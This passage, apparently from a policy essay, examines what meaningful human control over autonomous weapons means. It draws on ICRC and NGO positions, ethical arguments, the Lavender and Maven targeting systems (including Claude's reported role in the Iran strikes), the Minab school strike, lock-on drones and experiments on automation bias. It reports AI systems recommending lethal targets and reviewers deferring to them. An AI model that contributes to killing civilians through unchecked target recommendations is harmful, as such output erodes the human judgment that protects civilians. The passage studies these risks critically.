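- supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off, as far as feasible, and otherwise a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism

The restriction to objectives "by nature" excludes objects that are lawful targets only for a time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. An earlier draft of the Geneva text contained this restriction, but the version before delegates in August omitted it, and the ICRC asked them to restore it. The ICRC also proposed banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact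 of one or more persons". On 3 December, a post on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), renewed the call for such a ban.

Under these rules, order 3 would be lawful only in a box without civilians, so the ICRC would forbid both versions of the numerical example. Order 4 would be unlawful everywhere. The ICRC warns that a person's legal status can change quickly, and that large-scale use of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could violate the rule against denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors). Hitoshi Nasu, whose West Point article the ICRC cites, reached a similar conclusion.

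*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the Stop Killer Robots coalition, calls for rules on meaningful human control and a ban on anti-personnel systems, but not for a human decision on each target. The coalition worries that diplomats' focus on compliance with existing law may lead them to neglect human control as an aim in itself.

Human Rights Watch once came closer to demanding individual approval. Its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, including those with a human supervisor whose role was too limited to matter. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) instead proposed a general duty to keep meaningful human control, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and further obligations for other weapons that select their own targets. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) repeated the call for a treaty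 shortly before the November conference.

All three organisations therefore treat people and objects differently. They would prohibit target profiles that represent people, which in effect would require a human to approve each human target. For tanks and radars, they would accept approval of a class within limits, though the ICRC's limits are much tighter than those in most national policies.

A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not guarantee that anyone thinks carefully about human targets. An officer who clicks through a software-generated list of names is not using an autonomous weapon as the ICRC defines it. The ICRC's position paper does not cover such decision-support tools, but Sharkey's objection to level 3 matters most for them.

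### Control without a click

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, define control in a way that does not depend on who presses a button. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for what they do when they act through a process that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper derives two conditions for machines from this theory.

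The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. One way to test this is to ask whether the weapon would still have struck if there had been a good reason not to. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

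A click for each target is not enough to meet these conditions. A reviewer who approves every detection within two seconds would also approve one that was a school bus, so the strikes do not track the reason to spare civilians. If the reviewer also does not know how the software finds its targets, and nobody else in the chain both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, the tracing condition is not met either.

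Human approval of each target is not necessary either. Suppose an officer gives order 3 for a stretch of desert that patrols have found empty of civilians. The officer knows the munition's error rates and accepts responsibility for the result, and the munition aborts when a match is poor. Nobody approves a particular tank, yet the strikes respond to the reasons that matter there and a person is responsible for them.

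This account explains why a short, well-informed order covering a class of targets can involve more control than hurried approval of many individual targets. It gives less guidance on how much tracking is enough, since no weapon responds to every relevant reason. For a tank in an empty desert, the relevant reasons are few and a commander can anticipate most of them. Under order 4, the relevant reasons include surrender, injury and a farmer's reasons for carrying a rifle. A munition that cannot recognise these reasons fails the tracking condition, however well its commander understands the munition.

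### The argument from dignity

Religious leaders object to machines choosing human targets even if the machines make no mistakes. In 2024 Pope Francis told the G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The Holy See's latest statement, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026), calls for the "disarming" of AI. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, summarises the encyclical's warning that handing decisions about force to machines undermines the basis on which any war could be justified. He also finds in it an objection to reducing a person to a means, a thing to be processed.

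One reply is that an order to attack a bounded class of targets is still a human decision. The ICRC itself insists that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. A commander who gives order 4 has decided that armed people in a specified place should die during a specified half hour, and can be held responsible for that decision.

Owuamanam, a Jesuit scholastic with experience of humanitarian work in Nigeria, anticipates this. He accepts that a human may authorise the weapon, but objects that nobody, when a life is taken, "holds that death in conscience and chooses it". Orders 1 and 4 do differ in this way. But the objection also applies to much of ordinary warfare. A gun crew shelling a trench does not choose a particular death, and neither does a sailor laying a mine. Owuamanam would have to condemn those acts too, or explain why choosing the place and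 moment of an explosion is enough.

He also compares autonomous weapons to poison, which he says states banned because its users can't predict or control whom it kills. The comparison is a weaker argument against a bounded order, because limits on place, time and target are meant to make the effects predictable. It is a stronger argument against order 4 than against order 3, because people are harder to classify than tanks.

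Owuamanam does not ask for human approval of every target either. He wants to ban systems designed to target people and strictly regulate the rest, which could permit order 3. But a tank has a crew, and under order 3 nobody chooses their deaths individually. If dignity requires someone to choose each death, that requirement should cover the crew too. A defender of the distinction could reply that the munition is aimed at a vehicle and does not reduce anyone to a pattern of data, but that difference may matter little to the crew. The ICRC's legal argument, about how quickly a person's status can change, is a stronger basis for distinguishing people from tanks.

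## What battlefield use, experiments and surveys show

Sharkey's objection to hurried approval depends on how people behave when software recommends a target. The best-known evidence comes from Gaza, where Israeli officers used a system called Lavender to decide whom to bomb. Lavender only recommends targets, but it is relevant because a person approved each name.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army's Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), Israeli intelligence officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one officer said the human reviewers served as a "rubber stamp" and spent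 about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers knew that about 10% of the names were errors.

At 20 seconds a name, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. If the error rate held throughout, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Checking that the target was male would catch very few of these errors, because a man with only a loose connection to a militant group would pass.

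The Israeli military replied that the data was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the officers were anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts. The military and the officers contradict each other less than they seem to, because a person can make the formal decision in only 20 seconds.

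Later reporting casts doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) call the early accounts of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect" in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. In their view, officers' use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders had in effect approved a class (anyone the system rated above a certain level), and the officers who reviewed names were applying that decision. Without records of how long reviews took and how many names officers rejected, outsiders cannot tell how much the individual approvals added.

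The Conversation describes a separate system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when people on Lavender's list came home, often to their families. An officer who had checked only the name had not considered who else would be in the house.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

In its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used the Maven Smart System, target-recommending software built by the data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence, and it also drew on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. People familiar with the system said it had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Reece (2026). The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Maven also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike.

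US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign in Iran, according to the Post report reprinted in The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). After 38 days the total was above 13,000, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, though each review could have taken longer because planners had prepared many targets before the war and different teams could work at the same time. But the software also reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which twenty soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor,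 2026) said that the software had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, insisted that humans had approved the strike. This was individual approval of a fixed site, like order 1 (strike the tank seen at this point), and it failed to prevent the deaths.

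Accounts of the cause agree that the information was out of date. The school stood on what had been part of a military base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the target. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the analyst's note went unseen, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data.

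Accounts differ on the software's role in the strike. Semafor's sources blamed people. Bloomberg's later investigation listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside old imagery and staffing cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found Maven had recommended the site, and notes that the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the recommendation made reviewers less likely to check the site.

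Another human approval would not have saved the school unless the approver had newer information. Approving only the class of targets would not have helped either, if the commander had ordered strikes on every military building in the same database. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

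In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of such software in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, although supporters often argue that it will make strikes more accurate. Harm rose after the software was introduced, but a comparison over time cannot easily separate its effect from that of changes in the number of strikes or the rules for launching them.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

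People often cite Libya as the place where an autonomous weapon first attacked human beings. The claim comes from paragraph 63 of a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts, on fighting near Tripoli in 2020. According to the extract in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" and by other loitering munitions. It gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as an example of the autonomous systems, which it said were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The panel called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

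The word "or" means that remotely piloted aircraft may have carried out the attacks, and "remotely engaged" fits a human pilot at least as well as an autonomous drone. The sentence about programming describes the weapons' capabilities rather than any particular attack. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) points out that the panel also did not say for certain that the autonomous weapons had killed anyone.

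Even if a drone attacked without a data link, a person may have chosen the target, because a drone can lose contact with its operator after the operator has picked a particular lorry. The word "find" suggests that the panel meant a search, but the panel did not say what the operators had entered before launch. Without the drone's settings or recorded data, no one can tell whether they had approved one vehicle or any vehicle.

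### Lock-on drones in Ukraine

This distinction matters most in Ukraine, where both sides use drones that can finish a strike after losing contact. The pilot of a small attack drone normally steers by watching video from its camera, but jamming can cut the link to the pilot, and so can hills and buildings as the drone descends. Some drones therefore carry software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software then locates the same pattern of pixels in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre, even if the link fails.

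This is still individual approval, and Scharre and Horowitz would call such a drone semi-autonomous. But the software may lose the marked lorry and follow something that looks similar. And once the link has gone, the pilot cannot call off the strike if a civilian walks up to the lorry.

To choose its own target within a class, a drone has to recognise a tank that nobody has pointed out, often one that its crew has tried to hide. A Ukrainian developer interviewed by Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, said that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Air Force Times, which carried the same article, gives Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions.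 The software has probably improved since then.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to a person, because the risk of hitting civilians is too high. These are manufacturers' accounts, and units at the front may use the drones differently. The companies' reason also depends on how well the software works now, so they may change their minds when it makes fewer mistakes.

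### Air defence

Air defence has a longer record of crews supervising weapons that choose targets within a class. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in how the system tracked targets automatically and told friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They also blame an established practice of relying on the automatic settings, which meant that the crews supervising the system were a weak check on it.

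In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The crew decided on the individual target themselves, and their decision was worse than the one the system's data supported.

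Neither case shows how often such errors occur, because investigators study disasters rather than the many engagements in which the crew and the machine were both right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares air-defence incidents with accidents involving Tesla cars and airliners, and recommends better training, design and procedures.

### Experiments on human reviewers

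Unlike battlefield reports, experiments can measure how often people defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of each aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

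Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice would have matched their first answer about half the time, giving them no reason to change it, so they may have switched in up to 46% of disagreements. Some of these switches were from a wrong answer to a right one, so not all of them showed excessive trust. Participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, because they got only 53% right in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, barely better than guessing. People with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to follow its advice, at about 25%, compared with 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most.

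Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked only at the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information for a correct answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%.

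Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. A gap remains after the model adjusts for this, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove training caused it.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. According to the paper, the count covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the paper counts 516 trials, and 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce only about 524 trials with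 AI advice of any kind.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

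| Experiment | Participants | Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | Accuracy before and after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, in person | 135 | 58.3% | 72.1% to 53.8% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 423 | 67.3% | 65.0% to 41.3% |

The earlier numerical example assumed that a human reviewer would stop half of the wrong strikes. Holbrook's participants did worse, keeping their own view in only 42% and 33% of disagreements. They were more likely to do so when they had initially identified civilians or felt confident.

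The difference between the cadets and Holbrook's participants probably has much to do with the evidence each group had. The cadets could work out the answer from the picture, while Holbrook's participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. A reviewer in a real targeting cell could be in either position. The reviewers of the Minab strike seem to have been closer to Holbrook's participants, with nothing in front of them that contradicted the recommendation.

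None of these tasks is much like combat. Holbrook and colleagues say that theirs does not resemble military procedure, and most participants had no relevant training. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks like their real work, which suggests that experiments on the public exaggerate the problem. But these experiments may also understate it, because the advice in them was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate, because they stop checking. A reviewer who has seen software get 200 targets right may be less alert to the next one than someone in a 12-round game.

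People may also trust machines more on facts than on morals. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned a robot's moral advice, and none described following it blindly. This skepticism is a limited safeguard if the person approving a strike considers only identification ("is this a man?") and not the moral question.

All these experiments tested individual review. No participant had to choose a class of targets, draw a box on a map and judge what a weapon might find there. The experiments show that individual approval can be weak, but not whether commanders make better decisions about classes.

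### Polls, open letters and companies

Public opinion is clearer about full autonomy than about class approval. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Respondents gave higher ratings to using AI to "identify potential targets for future air strikes".

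The question about the defence system describes a kind of class approval but leaves out almost everything that the diplomats argue about, including whether a commander chose the type of target, set an area and a time limit, or could stop the system. "Enemy units" could mean tanks or soldiers. Someone who disliked the idea might still accept order 3 (any tank of one type, in a small box, for 30 minutes). The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose people have more direct experience of these weapons.

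AI researchers came closer to the distinction in a 2015 open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Thousands of them called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-defined criteria, which is close to order 4. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The ban would therefore not cover weapons whose targets a human approves individually, but the terms "offensive" and "beyond meaningful human control" make it arguable whether it would cover order 3. Signatories of the institute's 2018 pledge promised not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons, and said that nobody should delegate to a machine the decision to take a human life.

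Anthropic, whose model Claude helped Maven suggest targets in Iran, demanded that the US military not use its technology for fully autonomous targeting, and the Department of Defense banned the company in response, according to Responsible Statecraft. The military went on using Claude in Iran because it had not yet found a replacement. A rule against fully autonomous targeting permits software that proposes hundreds of targets, as long as people approve them, however quickly. Whether it forbids order 3 depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined.
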